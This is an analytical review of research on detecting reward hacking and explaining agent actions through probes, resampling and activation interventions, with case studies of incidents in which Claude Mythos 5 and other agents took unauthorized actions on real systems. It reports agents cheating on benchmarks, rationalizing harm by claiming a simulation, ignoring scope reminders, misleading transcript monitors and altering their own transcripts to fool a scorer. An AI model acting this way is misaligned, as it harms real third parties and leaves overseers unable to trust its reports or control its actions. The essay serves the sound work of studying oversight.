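Several teams have tried to predict reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three large open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. Depending on the model and benchmark, 50 to 96% of runs contained reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory when told to work it out, and reasoning about hidden tests. A stricter definition would presumably give lower rates, since a model can think about hidden tests and still solve the task honestly.

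Goodfire built its probe from the difference between average activations on simple, synthetic code examples. It then searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at converting images by hiding information in them. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general, not just a feature of code. But these passages only describe cheating, so the probe might also activate when an agent reads about cheating without doing it.

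Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. A probe's usefulness also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacked runs and flags 5% of honest ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half of all runs contain a hack, but only about 15% are correct if 1% of runs do. Benchmarks with very high hacking rates are also poorly suited to measuring false alarms, because they contain few honest runs.

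Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs and to find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. Using the probes as a training signal is riskier, because training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor.

### What a text baseline can do

A probe is worth using only if a simpler check of the text would not work as well. In a small arithmetic experiment, the reward program accepted either the right answer or a particular wrong number shown in the prompt. Within about five training steps, a model with half a billion parameters learned to copy the wrong number every time. A probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified it in every case. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565. When the reward program also required written working, the model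 did not learn to cheat. The experiment tested only one tiny model and an unusually obvious hack, so a probe may still help where no simple check exists.

Using activations isn't necessarily cheaper either. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trained a small network to detect reward hacking from agents' recorded trajectories, without their activations. Its AUC was 0.947, compared with 0.951 for a large language model that judged the same information. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the network caught 83% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%. The network also cost about ten thousand times less per trajectory.

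A trained probe uses activations and has been trained on the task, while an untrained judge has neither advantage, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of activations and training. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, either a probe or a word-frequency classifier beat the best language-model monitor on six of nine tasks. The word-frequency classifier has no access to activations, so training must account for some of the lead over the monitor.

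In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) made a fairer comparison. They fed finished trajectories to a separate model and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect unsafe behaviour. Across six benchmarks, the probe scored 80.7 out of 100 on a measure that weights safe and unsafe trajectories equally, while the best existing safety model scored 62.3. But fine-tuning the same model on the same data worked about as well as the probe. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 and the safety model 61.1. The probe also reads a second model's representation of the agent's behaviour, so it can help with detection but doesn't reveal the state of the agent that acted.

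### The same score in different situations

A score based on the agent's own activations can also be hard to interpret. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three small models on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier on SAE features to distinguish the version trained only on ordinary instructions from the version trained only on hacking examples. The labels recorded which version was running, not whether a piece of text was part of a hack.

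Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied this score to agents that reason briefly before each action. The agents played a text game about household tasks, to which the researchers had added cheating actions, such as choosing an easy grader. The Qwen model trained only on hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, but cheated in just 1% of its steps. The version trained on an equal mixture had an average of 0.89 and cheated in about 22% of its steps. (The published rates are twice as high, but they seem to count each cheating action under two labels. Halving them gives the study's own total of 184.)

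Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a monitor needs to combine the activation score with other information. They tested this by predicting the next action:

| Information available at the current step | AUC for any bad action | AUC for cheating actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Activation score, uncertainty about the next token, and context | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Context here includes the step number and the previous action. The results support the conclusion for bad actions in general, which include invalid and unhelpful ones. For cheating, the evidence is mixed. On a measure that gives more weight to the highest-ranked steps, adding uncertainty helped, but adding context as well removed most of the gain.

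Even the AUC of 0.77 may reveal little about individual steps. The version trained on an equal mixture was responsible for about 137 of the 184 cheating actions, but only 609 of the 7,322 steps. A detector that knew only whether this version was running would have an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{137}{184} - \frac{609-137}{7{,}322-184}\right) \approx 0.84.$$

In this version, the activation score alone reached an AUC of 0.83 for one length of reasoning, so it probably carries some information about single steps too. However, this was the best of several settings and included only 39 cheating actions.

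### Does an agent reason to compute or to remember?

To find out what causes an action, researchers have to change something, and text is easier to change than activations. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) changed text in a task where they always knew the true state. An agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. It saw at the start whether each file was locked. Later, a background program sometimes announced that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could always work out whether it was, because its observations and commands stayed in the context.

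Reasoning could help the agent work out the current locks, or it could serve as notes for later turns. The researchers separated these effects by switching reasoning on or off and by keeping or deleting the reasoning from earlier turns. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. With reasoning, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3%, and keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only half a percentage point, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern. Reasoning therefore helped mainly by letting the agent work out the current locks, at least in these eight-turn runs. In sixteen-turn runs, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, so the notes seem to matter more in longer runs.

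Notes can also become outdated. In 75 test cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the program then locked it. When Qwen3-8B had to act without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in context and in 10 cases without them. When it could reason again first, it moved the file in 21 cases with its notes in context. In all 21, the program had already switched the same file earlier in the run. Numbering the announcements roughly halved such errors, which suggests that the model was confusing one announcement with another.

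Extra text alone did not produce the benefit. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions for each model and inserted different text before the command. The entries show how many attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
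| Reasoning from another run | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The most surprising result came from the accurate table, which made the models attempt many more moves. They often moved files that the table listed as locked. The models' own reasoning must therefore do more than establish which files are locked. It may also connect that information to the rule about locked files.

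The researchers then swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for that history, but it did so in 43 pairs when given its reasoning for the unlocked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same affected the move in at most two pairs. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in one pair, so the action seems to follow the plan in the trace more than its individual statements of fact. When the program had switched the file in the meantime, swapping the reasoning still had a strong effect on Qwen3-8B but little on Qwen3.5-9B.

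An investigator could instead ask Qwen3-8B about the locks, or use a probe, but the model's answers don't explain most of the errors it makes without reasoning. Those answers had an AUC of 0.99 when a file's last stated lock was still correct, but 0.28 when it was outdated, because the model tended to repeat the old value. When the model acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files concerned files whose last stated lock was "locked" and had not changed since. It could probably have answered correctly about these files, but it moved or deleted them anyway.

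Activation patching also showed that the answers depended mostly on activations at the question, while the actions depended more on activations in the earlier history. The model may therefore work out an answer when asked, rather than report the state behind its action.

The full history stayed in context in every condition, so these experiments don't cover context compaction. The coding agent's summary left out the ban on editing tests, so the agent could not have recovered it by reasoning in turn 4. A retained note that mentioned the ban could have changed the outcome.

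### Beliefs that come before moves

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed an agent's belief about another player. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, of 30 rounds each. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting than by cooperating, but two players who both cooperate earn more than two who both defect. Each opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's previous move (tit for tat).

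After each sentence of the trace, the researchers asked the model which strategy the opponent was using and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer and kept the questions from affecting the game.

To filter out sentences that had no effect on the output, they also removed one sentence at a time and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They compared each change with the average for pairs of sentences equally far apart, because neighbouring sentences tend to affect each other most. They counted a later sentence as dependent on the removed one if the change was at least eight times this average. As with AttriCoT, the rest of the trace stayed fixed, so a sentence that passed this filter affected the predictions for the recorded text but not necessarily the move.

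The model's belief usually stabilized before its move did. The belief stabilized after a median of 29% of the trace against an opponent that always defected and 88% against tit for tat, while the move stabilized only at about 98%. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse.

Reasoning sometimes made the belief worse. Against tit for tat, the probability of the best move fell from 0.71 before the reasoning to 0.35 after it. In nearly 95% of the rounds that ended with a wrong belief about this opponent, the model had correctly identified the opponent earlier in the trace.

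Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for ideas that were missing from the trace. In one round, "exploit" appeared in the readings 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In about 71% of rounds, words for punishment or retaliation appeared in the readings but never in the trace. However, the researchers counted the top 20 words at every token, which gives such words many chances to appear.

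None of these results shows that changing the belief would change the move. The only intervention was removing sentences, and its effect was measured on predictions rather than on play. A more direct test would be to remove a concept from the activations as the belief settles, which Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave to future work. The history of the game could have caused both the belief and the move, with the belief appearing first. A correct belief also wasn't always necessary for choosing the best move. When the opponent played at random, the model identified it only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 0.87.

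### Why prediction isn't enough

A state can predict an action without causing it if both have the same cause. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 40% of late turns and 10% of early ones, and half of all turns are late. One direction in its activations tracks the length of the context but has no influence on what the agent does. That direction is high in 80% of turns with a shortcut and 40% of turns without one, so a probe that reads it predicts shortcuts with an AUC of 0.7. The probe estimates $P(\text{action} \mid \text{state})$, but explaining the action requires $P(\text{action} \mid do(\text{state}))$, the probability of the action after someone sets the state, which in this example is the same whatever value they choose.

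*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a similar real case. Agents received a list of three items and a request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam. When only one item matched, the agent should have acted, but four of the five models asked an unnecessary question at least 84% of the time. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model would ask and another to detect whether the request was ambiguous. The first probe was almost perfect, but this result meant little by itself because, for one model, a classifier that used only the content of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99.

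They then tested each direction by changing an activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt:

$$h' = h + (c - d^\top h)\,d,$$

where $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $c$ the new position along it. If the average position is 4 when the model asks and 1 when it acts, the milder setting moves the activation to 1 and the stronger one to −2, one full gap beyond the average for acting. With the stronger setting, the first direction turned 72 to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. The milder setting did so for only 12 to 20% in four models and 75% in the fifth.

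The direction for ambiguity had almost no effect in the two models where researchers tested it both ways. Making the request look clearer removed at most one of 74 questions in one model and none of 76 in the other. In four of the five models, the direction correctly indicated that the request was clear even when the model asked a question. An engineer who saw only the unnecessary questions might try to improve the model's detection of ambiguity, even though that detection already worked.

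The random controls were weaker than they look, because the researchers used them only at the milder setting, where the procedure barely moves an activation along a random direction. Qwen2.5-3B acted on the correct item in 95% of cases after the change, which is better evidence that the intervention did more than disrupt the model. However, the probe's direction wasn't the only one that changed decisions. In Gemma 2 2B, a direction obtained by instructing the model always or never to ask changed all 76 decisions at the milder setting, while the probe's direction changed nine.

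Another agent was much harder to steer through its activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They could predict fairly well from the last 12 tokens of reasoning how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. But steering towards a particular move at those tokens succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same size. Replacing the full activations at all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

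Changing the text had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted part of the reasoning from another decision, the model gave that decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its own original move 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that endorsed the second most likely move made that move the most likely in every case where the original move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the original move had a probability of at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the most likely move in 9.6% of cases.

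Text can only affect the move by changing the activations, so the contrast doesn't show that the activations were irrelevant. The edits covered only 12 tokens, and the model could still attend to the rest of its reasoning. The prediction also concerned how decided the model was, while the steering concerned which move it preferred.

### Interventions that would show a cause

An investigator who suspects that a particular state caused the coding agent's edit therefore needs more than one successful steering experiment. Each of these tests addresses a different alternative:

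| Test at turn 4 | Alternative it addresses |
|---|---|
| Move the state to a value typical of turns without such edits, and do the reverse in those turns | The state is a side effect |
| Make an equally large change in random directions | Any disturbance would change the edit |
| Change a related property, such as a general tendency to finish quickly | The direction works through something else |
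| Put the ban back into the summary, but restore the suspected state to its original value | The ban works by a different route |

The last test combines a change to the text with a change to the activations. If putting back the ban stops the agent from editing the tests, and restoring the old activation state makes it edit them again, the ban probably works at least partly through that state. If the agent still leaves the tests alone, the ban must be able to stop it in another way, although the state could still matter in other runs. Wilhelm and Kao's steering experiments show why the controls matter. Steering against the hacking direction reduced cheating in some versions of their agent, but they compared it only with unsteered runs, so a random change to the activations might have had a similar effect.

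The investigator also has to let the run continue. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents interact, one changed action alters the history that all later decisions depend on. Measuring only the immediate change can therefore miss the effect on the whole game. The same applies to a single agent with tools. Steering might stop the coding agent from editing the tests in turn 4, but if the tests still fail, the agent may make the same edit in turn 5.

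## What does a full investigation of one long trajectory look like?

The invented coding run has only one suspicious turn, but a real investigation may have to explain a run with thousands. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on real systems during a security test. The run contained about 1,880 actions in total. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

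In its first account, in July, Anthropic accepted this and described the incident as closer to an operational failure. It withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed based only on the model's own statements.

Whether the model believed its stated view depends partly on what counts as a belief, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about that. A belief should at least respond to evidence, stay much the same however the question is worded, and affect what the model does. The investigators read the trace to see how the model treated evidence, questioned copies of the model to see whether its answers were consistent, and resampled edited versions of the run to see what changed its actions. They also examined the activations for signs of a different view.

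### Reading the trace

The investigators used language models to classify how Mythos 5 described the tool outputs it received. It treated 72% of them as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for 27%. In only three cases, or 1%, did it clearly label an output as a sign of the real internet. (Three cases can't be 1% of 1,880 actions, so the percentages presumably refer to a subset of about 270.)

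One of the three was at action 81, where the model wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

Anthropic then showed each output on its own to fresh instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from a real system. The model could therefore recognize such evidence, but mostly didn't do so during the run.

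The comparison is not quite even, because the investigators asked the fresh instances a direct question, while the original model commented only when it chose to. Even among the outputs it commented on, though, it called only about 1.5% real. The fresh instances also lacked the context that gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the original model started out 99% sure it was in a simulation, and each output was twice as likely to occur on the real internet. Seven independent outputs would then make the real internet the more likely explanation, but these outputs weren't independent, because a replica good enough to fake one security certificate could probably fake the next. It would also help to know how often the fresh instances would have mistaken outputs from a well-made simulation for real ones.

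It is harder to excuse the model for never systematically testing whether the internet was real, even though its plan depended on the answer. In five places it responded to signs that the internet might be real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of these remarks accompanied a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't care about harm.

The investigators found no sign in the trace that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The model may still have known, since models don't write down everything that influences them. The trace did mislead another model, one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning, but about half when the investigators removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results.

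### Questioning copies of the model

The investigators questioned the model by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human and sampling a reply. One question was whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

| Part of the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Soon after the model committed to its plan, around action 70 | Up to about 88% |
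| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| From about action 250 to the first compaction, around action 870 | About 5 to 25% |
| Between the two compactions | Close to zero |
| After the second compaction, around action 1,690 | About 40%, then about 30% |

This share fell, and was close to zero when the model carried out the most harmful part of its plan. Fresh instances judged most of the outputs to be real, so the share should have risen if the model had been weighing the evidence.

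The compactions changed the answers abruptly and in opposite directions. A compaction adds no evidence about the outside world, so the jumps probably came from what the summaries kept, dropped or rephrased. Anthropic notes the jumps but doesn't trace them to particular sentences. A summary that stated as fact that the model was in a simulation would give it little reason to reconsider, while one that left out the model's arguments for this might make it less certain. An investigator therefore can't treat the answers from actions 1,600 and 1,700 as measurements of the same state at two different times.

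The model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about the real internet. It also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers instead of 13%, when the investigators described a question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. But offering privacy also implies that there is something to confess, which may explain the difference. The model acknowledged harm slightly less often right after a dangerous action than after other actions (13% against 17%), but this difference is too small to mean much.

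When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then claimed to be certain that the environment was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs, which assumes the model had a stable belief to report. In the locked-file experiments, Qwen3-8B seemed to work out its answers when asked, separately from whatever produced its actions. If Mythos 5 did the same, the contradictions show that it had no settled view, not that it was hiding one.

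### Changing the evidence

To test whether the model's view affected its actions, the investigators added technical details to the transcript, such as certificate information, that made the internet look either more real or more simulated. They then resampled five turns from two points. At action 58, the model was still exploring and had done nothing harmful, and by action 67 it was about to commit to its plan.

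At action 67, evidence of realism raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took unauthorized actions in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. Since 88% and 45% add up to 133%, the model did both in at least about a third of the replays with evidence of realism. In one replay, it wrote "proceeding regardless".

This is the best evidence that the stated view did not drive the behaviour, but it is inconclusive, because a model that writes that its target might be real may still think this unlikely. For example, the edits could have lowered its confidence that this was a simulation from 99% to 90%, which would be enough to change what it wrote but perhaps not what it did. Going ahead with a 10% chance of harming strangers would still be reckless, but it wouldn't show that the model disbelieved its own account.

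The model's behaviour did change when the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued along its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. So whether the host seemed real had some influence on the model's behaviour. It is less clear that the line worked by changing a belief, because telling the model that something is not part of the exercise is close to giving it an instruction.

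The investigators also tested an explicit instruction. They inserted a user message near points where the model had taken harmful actions, telling it that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity outweigh the instruction. It suspects the same effect contributed to the biased reading of evidence, and it found the pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth.

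A reminder might last longer in a live run than the lower rates suggest. If the turns after the earlier reminders came from the original run, as Anthropic's description suggests, the model saw a history in which it had already ignored the reminder three times. It would rarely produce that history itself, since it stops 90% of the time when the reminder is fresh. The 40% rate would then measure how the model behaves after it has repeatedly ignored the reminder. The rates are also all multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 replays per condition. With so few, the drop from 90% to 40% would still be clear, but the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% could easily be chance.

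Anthropic acknowledges a more general weakness of edited transcripts. Most of the original run stays in the context, so a replay may continue harmful behaviour because the earlier text already contains it. These experiments can show what would have stopped the model at action 67, but not why it got there.

### Looking for doubt in the activations

The investigators then looked for doubts that the model had not written down. They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words, and the template lens (T-lens), which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word.

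The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubt that it was simulated. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens gave high scores to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The sentences themselves contained no such words.

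Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. NLA descriptions can include made-up details, and the T-lens scores only single words, which are hard to interpret. The results would be more convincing if the two methods agreed, but "this is real" and "perhaps" are different concepts.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 19%. The part of the NLA that writes the descriptions sees no surrounding text, much like the fresh instances that judged 79% of the outputs to be real, so the descriptions may reflect its own judgement instead of the original model's. The word "real" is also ambiguous, because a description that calls a network or a database real may mean only that it works. False alarms also add up over the many tokens of an action, as in the search for unspoken test awareness.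 A useful baseline would be the rate of the same signal in runs where the environment really was simulated.

The T-lens result has an innocent explanation too. A sentence that calls the internet simulated is usually an inference, and people often write "probably" when they infer something. The activations may resemble those before "probably" because the sentence is an inference, even if they don't represent doubt about its content.

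The investigators also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They counted an answer as showing rationalization if at least ten of its tokens had descriptions of rationalization in at least three of five NLA samples. This was true of 103 answers, or 4%. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing".

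Anthropic itself suggests a benign reading, that the NLA may have only described the text. In these answers, the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued with its task afterwards. Showing that the conclusion came first and the argument was made to fit it would require an intervention, such as removing the drive to continue from the activations and checking whether the argument changes. None of the activation results comes from an intervention.

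Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a problem here because the dispute is about whether the model's statements can be trusted. Resampling doesn't depend on the model's honesty, and it produced the clearest results in this case. Overall, the evidence supports Anthropic's charges of biased reasoning and recklessness much better than it supports deliberate deception.

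### Tracing the bias to training

The investigators also searched the model's training for a cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated, which was true in those tasks. A model trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain. But these episodes became rarer during training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently.

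Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which it took a version of the model from partway through training and trained it further on a wider range of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. These included impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The experiment shows that training can reduce the bias, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

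### A run in which the model stopped

In a second run, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on real systems during a security test. But it first made a more serious attempt to determine whether the internet it had reached was real, spending roughly 50,000 tokens on tests. It decided that it was in a replica, continued, and stopped hundreds of actions later when it recognized the name of a real company.

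While deliberating, this model labelled 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. Fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence to be real, so this model was also biased, though less than Mythos 5. Part of the difference arises because the analysis covers only the stretch in which the model was considering the question. When the investigators replayed that stretch, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

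The decision to stop looks like good judgement in the transcript, but replays showed that it was partly luck.

| Change at the point where the model had stopped | Replays that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Identifying details of the company made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |
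| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |

What the model wrote about its situation clearly affected what it did next. This is consistent with the Mythos 5 results, because there the investigators changed the evidence and let the model interpret it, whereas here they wrote the conclusion into its reasoning. In the locked-file experiments, too, actions followed the plan in the trace more closely than the facts in the history.

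It is hard to infer from the 5.5% how long the model would otherwise have continued. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The research model also behaved as if it wanted to end the task. The investigators added an option to stop without penalty if the environment had failed. The model took it in every replay that began when its original target became unavailable, and in 40% of replays that began when it was debating whether the internet was real.

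When asked follow-up questions, the model always admitted at least some bias, and in 28% of answers it also revised its view and concluded that the environment was real. However, in the example Anthropic gives, the question described the biased treatment of evidence before asking whether it was biased, so a model that tends to agree with its user would admit bias anyway.

The internal evidence was again weak. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA's descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalization in ten of the 210. The investigators found no reliable sign of it in control answers, where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

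This control can't rule out the benign reading, because an answer that stops contains no argument for continuing that the NLA could describe. The control may also have been too small. If it consisted of the 15 remaining answers, and they had the same rate of signals as the other 210, the chance of finding none would be about even.

### Editing the summary instead of the transcript

In October 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of a July incident in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

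Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used context compaction as an experimental tool in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, their work for AISI. They compacted the most serious run just before a key event and added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the person affected was real and unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the situation. Editing a summary disturbs the record less than editing a transcript, because a summary is normally the model's only account of earlier work.

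The original summary described real people and parts of the environment with words such as "persona" and "sim", which carried over an assumption from the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in all their experiments, so the results show that the model could continue without the original wording, but not how much that wording had contributed.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. With only 25 replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% would be concerning when the model has been explicitly told not to attack.

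The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. Six of seven models often continued even in situations where, when asked, they answered that continuing would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the person was simulated. In one, the model reasoned that a proper exercise would never require harming a bystander, so its target could not be a bystander. This assumes that the exercise required the harmful action. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

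All the invalid arguments favoured a simulation, which the researchers take as evidence of motivated reasoning. But they knew the person was real, so they could more easily have overlooked invalid arguments for that conclusion. A better test would include matched cases in which the person was simulated. This objection applies less to their other evidence. In replays with all 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 about the person after every turn, and it answered "simulated" more often as the replay went on, although it had learned nothing that supported this. This resembles the decline in Anthropic's September analysis and again suggests that acting on an assumption strengthens it.

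The September and October analyses both found that newer models behave better. In 100 simulated scenarios that AISI built, Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of samples and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that newer models behave well because they recognize the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its traces, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often.

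Järviniemi and colleagues based their findings on behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions. They acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the model they were investigating, which makes them hard to verify. Steering a model away from recognizing a test, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would address the disagreement more directly but requires access to the model's activations.

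### An investigation with transcripts alone

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had far less to work with in its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

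This ruled out questioning, resampling and studying activations. The investigators could reconstruct what the agents did, compare the agents' accounts and look for motives in their reasoning. They could not change a stated motive and run the model again to check whether that motive had affected an action. According to Henry, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91 pages.

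Even the transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read the transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. METR found false passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it found were small, but it couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones.

Altered transcripts would also mislead an investigator who has the model. Rerunning the model on an altered transcript would produce activations that never occurred in the run, as would using the wrong context after a compaction, and the output of a probe or an NLA wouldn't show the error. An investigator who wants to study activations later therefore needs a copy of each input and output, stored where the agent can't edit it.

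Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so others can check Anthropic's reading of the trace and show the tool outputs one at a time to other models. Only Anthropic can repeat the work on activations. METR has agreed to investigate the September incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
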